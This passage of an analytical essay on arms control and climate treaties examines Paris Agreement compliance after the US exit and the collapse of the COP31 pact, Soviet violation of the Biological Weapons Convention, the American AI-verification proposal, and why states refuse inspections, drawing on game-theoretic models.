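Filing new pledges takes more effort than staying a member, so it is a somewhat better test. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, and most countries missed the deadline. By that September, only 60 countries, with 63 percent of world emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted new pledges, according to the UNFCCC draft. The summit never adopted that draft, but the figure is a simple count that nobody seems to have disputed. It represents more than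 four-fifths of the parties, and most of the pledges arrived after Trump had given notice. But it measures only whether governments sent in a document, and a pledge to do what a government had already planned counts the same as an ambitious one.

### Ambition

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world would warm by 2100 if countries carried out their pledges in full, and how much it would warm under their current policies. The figures for the 2024 and 2025 reports below come from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 come from ABC News.

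| UNEP report | Warming if countries fulfil their pledges | Warming under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | up to 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025, so the actual progress was smaller than it appears. UNEP attributes the rise in the pledge-based projection in 2026 to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. A country outside the agreement has no pledge to count, so this projection can rise even if every other government keeps its promises. The projection based on current policies did not change. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, expects the change in US policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century. That is a loss, but it comes from the United States and is not evidence that other countries have weakened their pledges.

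Their pledges were already far too weak for the agreement's goal. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. In its most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and falls back to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow that path, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the current pledges would cut them by only 11–15 percent, even if governments carried out every one.

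According to the same report, emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015, but by only 0.8 percent a year after 2016. They were still growing, however, and these figures alone don't show that the treaty caused the slowdown.

### Finance

An American exit probably matters most for climate finance. A country may build solar farms because they are cheap, but it has much less reason of its own to pay for flood defences abroad. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the US plan for international climate finance. The Biden administration had estimated American climate finance at about $11 billion for 2024.

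Rich countries had promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year for developing countries, and they exceeded this amount by a growing margin in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the UNFCCC draft. Those years all came before the second exit, so they don't show how finance has fared since. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) links to an analysis that found a 70 percent fall in climate finance pledges as countries met for the November 2026 summit. Timing may explain part of the fall, since the large climate funds collect pledges in rounds.

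In 2025, governments had also called for the money for adaptation, meaning protection against the effects of climate change, to triple by 2035 (EESI's *Looking to COP31, Here's Where Key Past COP Announcements Stand*). A year later they discussed a $120 billion target but couldn't agree on a figure. Without a dollar amount or an agreed starting point, it will be hard to say whether anyone has kept the promise.

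### The failed pact at Antalya

The parties meet every year at a conference called a COP. They have never agreed on a voting rule, so they take major decisions by consensus, and any party can block a text by insisting on its objection.

COP31 took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, with Australia leading the negotiations. The two countries proposed an "Antalya pact", an overall political statement that diplomats call a cover decision. On 22 November, nearly two days after the scheduled close, the Turkish president of the conference announced that there was no consensus on the pact, according to Xinhua's *UN chief voices disappointment at COP31 outcome* (2026).

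According to Carbon Brief, the European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours. The pact contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Some countries also thought it relied too heavily on carbon capture and storage, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026). Many developing countries were unhappy about the lack of progress on finance.

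Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely partly on unnamed sources. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and claimed that 130 countries supported a roadmap for it. But negotiating groups representing more than 100 developing countries opposed mentioning the transition. Many of these countries said they would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. The EU could answer that it was defending an existing commitment, since all countries had agreed to the transition in Dubai in 2023.

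The failure did not stop the pledging cycle, which doesn't require a cover decision. The conference adopted other decisions, including one on measuring progress in adaptation and another on a mechanism to help workers and communities affected by the move away from fossil fuels. But the parties did not agree on the work programme for cutting emissions, on guidance about what pledges should contain, or on reforming how they take decisions. These three items now pass to the next session, in Ethiopia in November 2027. So the conference could still administer the agreement but did not settle several of the questions that might have made it more demanding.

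The parties that rejected the pact wanted it to be stronger, so they do not seem to have been copying the United States. The American absence may still have hurt the talks, because a government willing to offer money could perhaps have helped broker a deal between those who wanted stronger language on fossil fuels and those who wanted finance. But the same dispute had divided the previous summit, and consensus among nearly 200 governments was also difficult to reach when the United States took part.

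The collapse has led to calls for majority voting, including from independent experts quoted in *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* (Berwyn, 2026). On 3 December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced changes to how his organisation runs, but they don't include dropping consensus (*UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks*, The Straits Times, 2026). Voting would let most countries adopt stronger texts over the objections of a few. But those few would first have to agree to the change, and could still ignore the result of a vote they lost or leave.

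### Did other governments follow the American example?

A government can stay in the agreement and lower its ambitions, which is harder to spot than an exit. The American departure might encourage this. Governments could see less point in costly cuts if the world's second-largest emitter won't make any, and opponents of climate policy in other countries could cite the American exit to support their case.

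Research from before the second exit gives some reason to doubt that either effect is large. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) reviews data, archives and interviews and concludes that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do. It argues that a country's policy depends mainly on the domestic fight between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. This challenges the free-riding account of climate politics in general. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) reports survey experiments in China and the United States, in which other countries' failure to keep their promises did little to reduce public support. But public opinion is only one influence on governments, and it may matter less in China than in the United States.

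Events since the second notice of withdrawal are broadly consistent with this. Every one of the 20 largest economies except the United States either cut its emissions in 2025 or slowed their growth, according to UN figures reported by ABC News. In 2025, UNEP predicted that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the American policy reversals in the coming years, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* article from that year. China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said in Brussels in June 2026 that some countries staying out would not stop or slow the process, as the Thai news site RYT9 reports. A government can make a statement like this without acting on it, so the emissions figures are better evidence.

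This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the withdrawal. Many governments were already preparing their 2035 pledges when Trump gave notice, and nobody can observe what they would have promised if he hadn't. Some may have chosen softer targets because of the American exit, which would be consistent with how weak the pledges are overall.

The United States can also put direct pressure on other countries. In October 2025, members of the UN's shipping agency postponed for a year a vote on charging ships for their emissions, after the American government had threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs and other penalties. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that American diplomats were trying to make other countries pull back on climate action too. If they succeed, it will be because a powerful country undermined the agreement from outside,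 a danger its members would face even if no other country wanted to free ride.

### Resilient or undemanding

There is a good case that the agreement is resilient. The United States, its largest economy, left twice, and no other country had followed by the time of the second exit. Most parties filed new pledges, and the regular meetings continued. The agreement's flexible design also makes it easy to rejoin. The United States did so in 2021 and soon offered a much stronger target than its previous one. A pledge can also have force at home that it lacks abroad. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court relied partly on the Paris temperature goal when it ordered lawmakers to set clearer emission targets for the years after 2030.

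The other reading is that the agreement lasts because it requires so little. In the previous section's model of 100 identical countries, cutting emissions costs a country 2.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1, so no country cuts on its own. If the cost fell to 0.9, every country would cut, whatever the others did. A treaty in which all of them pledged to cut would then have full membership and perfect compliance, and if one country left, the others would still cut. But the treaty would have achieved nothing, because the countries would have cut their emissions without it.

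More than 90 percent of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels would, according to Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. Solar power generated 1 percent of the world's electricity ten years ago, and in 2025 it met nearly three-quarters of the growth in demand, according to Guterres (2026), in *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*. Guterres adds that clean energy is advancing even where political opposition is strongest. That is encouraging for the climate, but if countries build solar farms even when their governments oppose climate policy, the Paris Agreement can't be responsible for much of that construction.

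This is a problem for the UN's main claim on behalf of the agreement. Stiell says that without UN climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with around 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges. The UNFCCC draft made a weaker claim, that some projections from before the agreement had exceeded 4°C. A large part of the difference between the old and new forecasts comes from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. The 2.6°C figure also assumes that governments will do everything they have promised, and under current policies the projection is 2.8°C.

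The treaty may have helped to lower those costs, since pledges encourage governments to subsidise clean energy and manufacturers' costs fall as they produce more. But solar panels had become much cheaper before 2015, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments might have adopted the same policies without the agreement. Researchers who studied Kyoto could at least compare countries with and without targets, whereas almost every country has a pledge under Paris, so there is no good comparison group.

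The record better fits the view that the Paris Agreement survives because it demands little. The agreement did not prevent a large rise in American emissions while the United States was a party, and the other countries' pledges would achieve at most a third of the cut needed by 2035. It has survived as a system for setting and reporting targets, which probably makes some governments do more than they otherwise would. There is little evidence that it can make a reluctant major emitter do anything costly. An AI agreement with the same design might also keep its members, but they could not count on restraint becoming cheaper every year, as clean energy has.

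## Secret violation: Soviet biological weapons under the 1972 Convention

Biological weapons are far easier to hide than a missed Paris target, because other countries can estimate a government's emissions. The Soviet Union helped to draft the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, joined it, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Western governments suspected a violation within a few years, but they learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

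### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes and toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, for example with a vaccine.) Article I also forbids equipment designed to use them as weapons. Article II requires parties to destroy what they already have or turn it to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons in war.

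The test in Article I, known as the general-purpose criterion, depends on what a microbe is for and not on which microbe it is. The ban therefore extends automatically to organisms that nobody had heard of in 1972. But two laboratories can do nearly the same work, one legally and the other illegally. A party may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and an inspector who finds them still has to judge what the owner intends. The equipment for making medicines can also make weapons, as Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, points out. For this reason, some experts doubt that true verification, meaning the gathering and judging of evidence on whether parties comply, is possible at all. (The chips in a data centre raise a similar problem, since they can train a forbidden AI model as well as a permitted one.)

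Britain, which proposed the treaty, wanted a procedure for investigating complaints. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, as it did in most arms talks of the time, and the United States did not press the point. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, partly because his advisers thought they added little to American nuclear weapons. If the weapons were of so little use, a Soviet violation would do little harm, and American officials doubted that inspectors could find one anyway.

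The negotiators settled for a duty to consult and a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. The convention still has no formal inspection process, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes in comparing five security agreements.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, Yury Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, helped persuade the country's leaders that the new science of genetic engineering had military uses. The government created Biopreparat in 1973–74, after it had signed the convention. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian enterprise that made vaccines, antibiotics and other medical products. This cover story was partly true, because it did make them. But its main institutes worked on weapons for the defence ministry, and many of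 its employees did not know this.

Most figures for Biopreparat's size come from Ken Alibek, its deputy head until 1992, who then moved to the United States. He estimated that it had more than 30,000 staff at about 40 sites, and that the whole Soviet programme had about 60,000. The larger figure includes the army's own laboratories and an agricultural branch that worked on diseases of crops and livestock. These estimates come from one man and include many people who did civilian work, but other evidence also points to a programme with tens of thousands of staff.

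Biopreparat's two main tasks were to develop weapons more effective than those of the 1960s and to keep factory capacity in reserve for a war. Its plants could make ordinary products in peacetime and switch to weapons if the government mobilised. The Soviet Union therefore did not need large permanent stocks, and the plants would have looked like pharmaceutical factories to a foreign visitor.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

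In April 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed privately bought meat from infected animals. The KGB confiscated hospital records. Reports reached the West through Russian émigrés, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. American officials already suspected that the anthrax had come from an army compound in the city. Soviet officials repeated the story about the meat, and in 1988 they sent doctors on a tour of the United States to present it.

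The Soviet account was believable because anthrax, mainly a disease of livestock, was common in the region, and people can catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, considered it plausible for years.

Two sets of evidence later showed it was false. Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, pathologists in the city, had hidden their notes and tissue samples from the KGB. In 1993, they and two colleagues published the results of 42 autopsies. The victims had severe damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, which is typical of people who have inhaled anthrax, not those who have eaten it.

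Meselson led a team that visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and published its study in the journal *Science* in 1994. The researchers could not enter the army compound, so they interviewed survivors and victims' families and worked out where people had been during the day. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the compound to the edge of the city. Beyond the city, livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Records from the local airport showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold and eaten, and there is no reason why those places should all lie downwind of the compound.

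The study established that the anthrax came from the army compound, but a map of victims could not show why the army had it. Under the general-purpose criterion, a laboratory testing vaccines could have had the same accident without breaking the convention. Only people from inside the programme were able to establish the army's purpose.

### Defectors and a confession

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a huge programme with a civilian front. The American and British governments raised this with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him at home or endanger other negotiations. In January 1991, their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and were convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts denied it.

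On 11 April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, ended the denials by confirming that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme. He also ordered an end to such work. The next month Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak there, told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused it.

Unilateral monitoring, done without the other party's help, had produced suspicion but no proof. The United States first formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention in January 1984, and the Soviet government denied it. American pressure worked better when the violation was visible, as with a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* reports that the United States told the Soviet Union it would sign no new agreements on strategic weapons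 until the radar violation was corrected. The radar was the size of a stadium and satellites could photograph it, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down. A satellite photograph of a Biopreparat institute could not show whether the people inside were working on weapons.

### Two attempts to settle the matter

In September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to exchange visits under what became known as the trilateral process. American and British experts visited more of Biopreparat's sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited laboratories and drug factories in the two Western countries. One of the factories was a Pfizer plant in Indiana, on a site where the US army had prepared to make biological weapons during the Second World War. The Russians questioned whether the plant could still make them. The three governments never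 agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and by the later 1990s the process had stalled. No Western team ever visited the three main army laboratories, at Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk.

The convention had no provision for inspections, so from 1995 to 2001 its parties also negotiated a supplementary treaty, or protocol, of about 200 pages to add them. Parties would have had to declare the laboratories and factories most relevant to the convention and accept visits to them, and an international body could have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001, the Bush administration rejected the draft. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits could expose the secrets of American drug companies and of research on defences against biological attack. Later that year it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and verification talks have made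 little progress since.

The first of these objections has some force, because a country that cheated could leave a secret laboratory off its declaration or claim that a weapons laboratory was working on vaccines. The 1991 visits suggest that inspections would still have been useful, since the experts saw enough in a few days to reject the official story. But those experts knew where to go and what to ask because they had Pasechnik's information. Without a defector, they might have learned much less from the same visits. Inspections would also have made a programme on Biopreparat's scale riskier and more expensive to hide, even if they could not prove that a country was complying.

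### Why Moscow cheated

The simplest explanation for the violation is that the Soviet Union did not expect to get caught. In the repeated game described earlier, the longer cheating goes unnoticed, the more weight (δ) a state must put on the next round for restraint to be the better choice. If the other side takes k rounds to notice, this requires δᵏ ≥ 0.5. If a round is a year, and we count the 17 years from the convention's entry into force to Yeltsin's admission, δ must be at least 0.96.

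Even this overstates the deterrent, because in the game the other side responds to cheating by cheating too. The United States had given up biological weapons before the treaty and did not want to build them again. Moscow risked embarrassment and damage to other negotiations, but not a biological arms race. A state that expects the other side to comply whatever happens gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying in every round, so it does better by cheating however much it values future rounds.

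The United States and Britain faced no inspections either, yet they gave up their biological weapons. A low risk of getting caught therefore does not explain why Moscow wanted such weapons.

Many former participants have said they believed that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he was sure of it until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation to former American weapons sites and found no sign of a programme. The United States may have been partly responsible for this belief. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian, the FBI used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. If so, the deception may have encouraged the Soviet Union to violate the convention.

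This explanation has two weaknesses. People who worked on banned weapons have an obvious reason to say they thought they were defending their country. The belief also did not depend much on evidence. According to Alibek, officials in Moscow wanted the delegation to report that the American programme still existed, whatever the delegates had seen.

Soviet commanders may also have expected a military advantage, especially once the United States had given up its biological weapons. But secret weapons cannot deter anyone, so the programme made military sense only if the Soviet Union might use them in a major war. There is little reliable evidence of when or how it would have used them, and the relevant Russian archives remain closed. Igor Domaradsky, a scientist who helped set up the programme, later wrote that its results had not justified the enormous cost.

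Bureaucratic interest explains more of the record. Soviet genetics had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories Stalin supported, and military money offered biologists a way to catch up with the West. The army got new weapons, and officials got institutes, budgets and promotions. This helps explain why the work continued under Gorbachev, who was seeking better relations with the West, and why Yeltsin's decree did not open the army's laboratories. It doesn't explain as well why the Politburo approved the programme. Fear of an American programme, or the hope of getting ahead of one, probably mattered more then.

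### Why the convention survived

The violation was easy to forgive by the time it was exposed, because the government that had cheated no longer existed and its successor had confessed and promised to stop. The other parties also had little to gain by leaving. Most had never wanted biological weapons, membership was almost no burden, and a state that left would have looked as if it was planning to build some. Even the United States, which had most reason to feel cheated, would have gained only the right to make weapons it had rejected in 1969.

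The convention gained members after the scandal and had 186 parties at the end of 2024 (U.S. State Department, 2025). In its annual compliance report, the department currently accuses only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, though it also raises concerns about research in China and Iran. The convention also failed to stop two other countries. South Africa, a party, ran a small secret programme in the 1980s, and Iraq built weapons after signing the convention but before ratifying it.

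It is hard to know how much of the remaining restraint the convention causes, because secret programmes are hard to count and most members would probably not have built biological weapons anyway. For those members, the treaty is what Downs and colleagues call shallow. It probably does more to restrain states that are tempted. A government that has signed the ban can't openly buy the weapons, train its army to use them or threaten anyone with them, and it has to worry that defectors will expose a secret programme. None of this stopped the Soviet Union. For the rival states that most needed its restraint, the convention had collapsed even though it was still legally in force.

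### The accusations today

The State Department's April 2025 report concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, still has an offensive programme, and is violating Articles I and II. It cites extensive renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) that once worked on turning viruses into weapons, the closure of the main military sites to outsiders, and a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. This is suspicious, but a country that was secretive about legitimate defensive research might behave the same way. The American government may have stronger evidence that it keeps secret. If so, other countries have to take its word for it. In 2024 the two governments held no talks on the matter, and Washington imposed sanctions on three Russian state bodies and four companies.

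The convention's own reporting system has not helped much. Since 1987, parties have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and past programmes, but they have no legal duty to do so. A record number, just over 110, filed one in 2024, but about four in ten did not. According to the State Department, Russia has never listed its military sites and regularly reports "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. China has filed every year since 1989 without mentioning the weapons programme that the United States believes it once had.

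Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has in turn claimed that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological research. That autumn it became the first party to take a complaint to the Security Council under the convention. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

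In June 2026, the Russian defence ministry announced that newly declassified American documents supported its claims about Ukrainian laboratories, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The month before, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had announced an investigation into American funding of 120 foreign laboratories, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. By the ministry's account, the documents include a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied the microbes behind plague, anthrax and other diseases. But public health and veterinary laboratories in many countries study these diseases, and the convention permits it. The map would show what the laboratories studied but not the purpose of the work. Gabbard's investigation still makes it harder for Washington to dismiss the claims as propaganda.

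The death in Siberia of a worker from a plague research centre has added to the mistrust. In October 2026 the United States warned Moscow that it was failing to meet its international health obligations by withholding details about the death. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Russia had provided little information. A weapons programme is hard to rule out when the government won't explain what happened, though an accident at a plague laboratory is not evidence of one.

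### The American AI proposal and the talks in Geneva

In 2022, the parties set up a working group to look for ways to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification. On 23 September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". American governments had resisted verification proposals for more than two decades. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

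Details have been scarce. A United States (2025) statement to a UN committee that October described a "suite" of tools for enforcement, verification and implementation rather than a single system. When the parties met in Geneva in December, the American delegation presented its ideas at a lunchtime event but submitted no working paper. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion.

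The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a longtime observer of the talks, describes what followed. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The speakers then avoided a question about how to check that such a system worked.

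Some uses of AI in verification are sensible. Fluegel suggests that AI could search public information for hints of a secret programme, since a country that hides one may leave traces in its purchases or in what its scientists stop publishing. But he finds no expert who thinks AI alone can fill the gap in verification. Software can compare only the records it has, and Biopreparat's important records were secret, while its public ones were partly true. Using AI also wouldn't give anyone the right to enter the laboratories at Sergiyev Posad. It might help inspectors decide where to look, but the convention still doesn't provide for inspectors.

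Russia praised the American proposal but still blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of the parties in December 2025, and the meeting ended after one day. The week before, the working group had failed to finish its report and had given itself three more weeks of meetings in 2026. By the end of the August session, the group had made progress on a body to review new science, but countries still disagreed sharply over controls on exporting biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that the draft report was by then in its seventh revision.

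The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the report could go to the convention's review conference in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Delegates were still discussing a path towards stronger verification. The version in the December 2025 draft would have created another working group to develop measures that might or might not be legally binding.

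## Why states refuse the inspections that would expose cheating

Inspectors would have made the Soviet biological weapons programme harder to hide. They can also help an honest state, which may have no other way to prove that it is complying. But states with no treaty violations to hide often refuse inspectors too, because inspectors may see more than the treaty covers.

The rule applied to the Soviet case, δᴸ ≥ 0.5 when cheating goes unnoticed for L rounds, shows what early detection is worth. It comes from adding up the cheat's payoffs, which are 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round:

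5(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸ/(1 − δ),

compared with 3/(1 − δ) for restraint, which is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᴸ. So δ must reach 0.84 when L is 4, and 0.93 when L is 10. Put the other way round, a state with a δ of 0.9 will comply if the other side would notice within six rounds, but not if it would take seven.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspections because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections that can prove compliance may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state. The usual explanation for the shortage of arms agreements, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove the other side's fear by allowing inspections.

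### A floor and a ceiling on monitoring

In the model, state B could build a new weapon and state A wants to stop it. In each period B can try to arm, at a cost. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows at once. If it fails, A may not notice. Under a deal, B doesn't arm, and A gives it better terms in return in whatever dispute they have. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends, and A may attack or build more weapons of its own.

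Suppose first that A has only unilateral monitoring, such as spies and satellites. The deal holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

- δ is the weight B puts on the next period, as before.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning how much better off the two states together are with the deal than without it.
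- k is what one attempt costs B.
- W is what B could get from a conflict once it has the weapon, and V is what it gets if A catches and punishes it first.

The left side is the most A can offer as a reward, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

Let δ = 0.9, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 3. These numbers are invented, and some would change with λ in the full model, but holding them fixed shows the pattern. When λ is 0.1, the temptation is 0.22 and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so τ must be at least 0.16. When λ is 0.3, the temptation is 0.76 and τ must be at least 0.78. The minimum τ is higher in the second case because B's breakout time, the time it needs to gain a decisive capability after it stops complying, averages just over three periods instead of ten.

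If spies can't detect enough, B can admit inspectors or report on its own activities. This cooperative monitoring raises τ, but it may also show A where B is weak. A could then do better by attacking, or by building weapons that exploit those weaknesses, than by keeping the deal. This creates a commitment problem, because A can't credibly promise not to use what it learns. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal has to be worth at least as much to each side as these alternatives, and beyond some level of openness it isn't valuable enough to satisfy both.

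Suppose that spies alone give a detection chance of 0.3, and that any openness above 0.6 is unsafe for B.

| Chance that arming succeeds in a period (λ) | Detection chance needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | Deal without inspections |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | Deal with inspections |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | No deal |

No level of monitoring works in the last row. B is tempted to cheat unless monitoring is at least 0.78, but once it exceeds 0.6, A is tempted to exploit what it has seen.

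Coe and Vaynman find that without the ceiling, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation. If A sees every attempt immediately, B gains no head start by signing. This result assumes that periods are short, so B can't get far before A responds. With the numbers above, certain detection is no longer enough for a deal once λ passes about 0.35. A very fast breakout could therefore prevent a deal even between states that have no other secrets.

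The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the treaty limits. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large and few, and inspectors can watch them without touring military bases. Turning that material into a bomb takes little space and could happen at almost any base, so a ban on that step would need far more intrusive inspections. The trade-off is also worse for secretive states, which have more to lose from an inspection. Coe and Vaynman show that when both states could arm, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

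### Iraq's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went to Iraq to make sure that it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq concealed parts of its programmes for years. It had suspended them by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003.

Almost all of Iraq's obstruction concerned sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office concealed Iraq's weapons work and also guarded Saddam. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would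 endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took Saddam's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed to his fears for his security. Coe and Vaynman reject the popular later explanation that he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, saying that no evidence supports it and plenty contradicts it.

The evidence for Saddam's fears is strong, but Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off is harder to accept. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion. Coe and Vaynman also point out that American-led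 investigators searched Iraq thoroughly after the invasion, at modest cost, but those investigators were working in an occupied country whose government had fallen.

Iraq may also have expected little in return for openness. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, disclosing past violations would not have lifted the sanctions, and Iraqi officials did not reliably carry out their leaders' orders. Saddam also risked little by delaying inspectors for an hour or two. The worst he faced, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), was continued sanctions and very limited military strikes. If Washington was never going to reward compliance, the deal would have failed even if the palaces had contained no secrets.

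### Armies and air forces between the world wars

The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s without any inspectors, because a ship that took years to build was hard to hide. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A country with conscription could call up trained men quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

France would not accept such limits without inspections. The Allies had already inspected Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who believed the inspections had worked. Keiger (2006) is much less impressed. In *Iraq post-1991*, he compares the inspections in Germany with those in Iraq, each of which lasted barely seven years, and finds that both suffered from disputes among the victors and a lack of independent intelligence.

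Britain refused inspections because it had neglected its defences. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", a shortage that was tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. Under the Locarno treaty, Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack. French inspectors who saw how little Britain had would have reason to doubt that promise. American officials similarly worried that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

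The American worry fits the model well, but the British one fits only loosely. In the model, the inspecting state might attack the other or out-arm it, whereas Britain feared losing the confidence of a friendly country. That is still a good reason to refuse inspectors, so the trade-off can arise even when they come from a state that nobody expects to fight.

### Counting missiles from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles on both sides, with inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union refused to admit the inspectors. American officials were privately uneasy too, because Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads worked. Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without inspections.

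Coe and Vaynman argue that by the time of SALT I, the United States trusted spy satellites to count Soviet launchers, so it could drop its demand for inspections. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited the silos and submarines.

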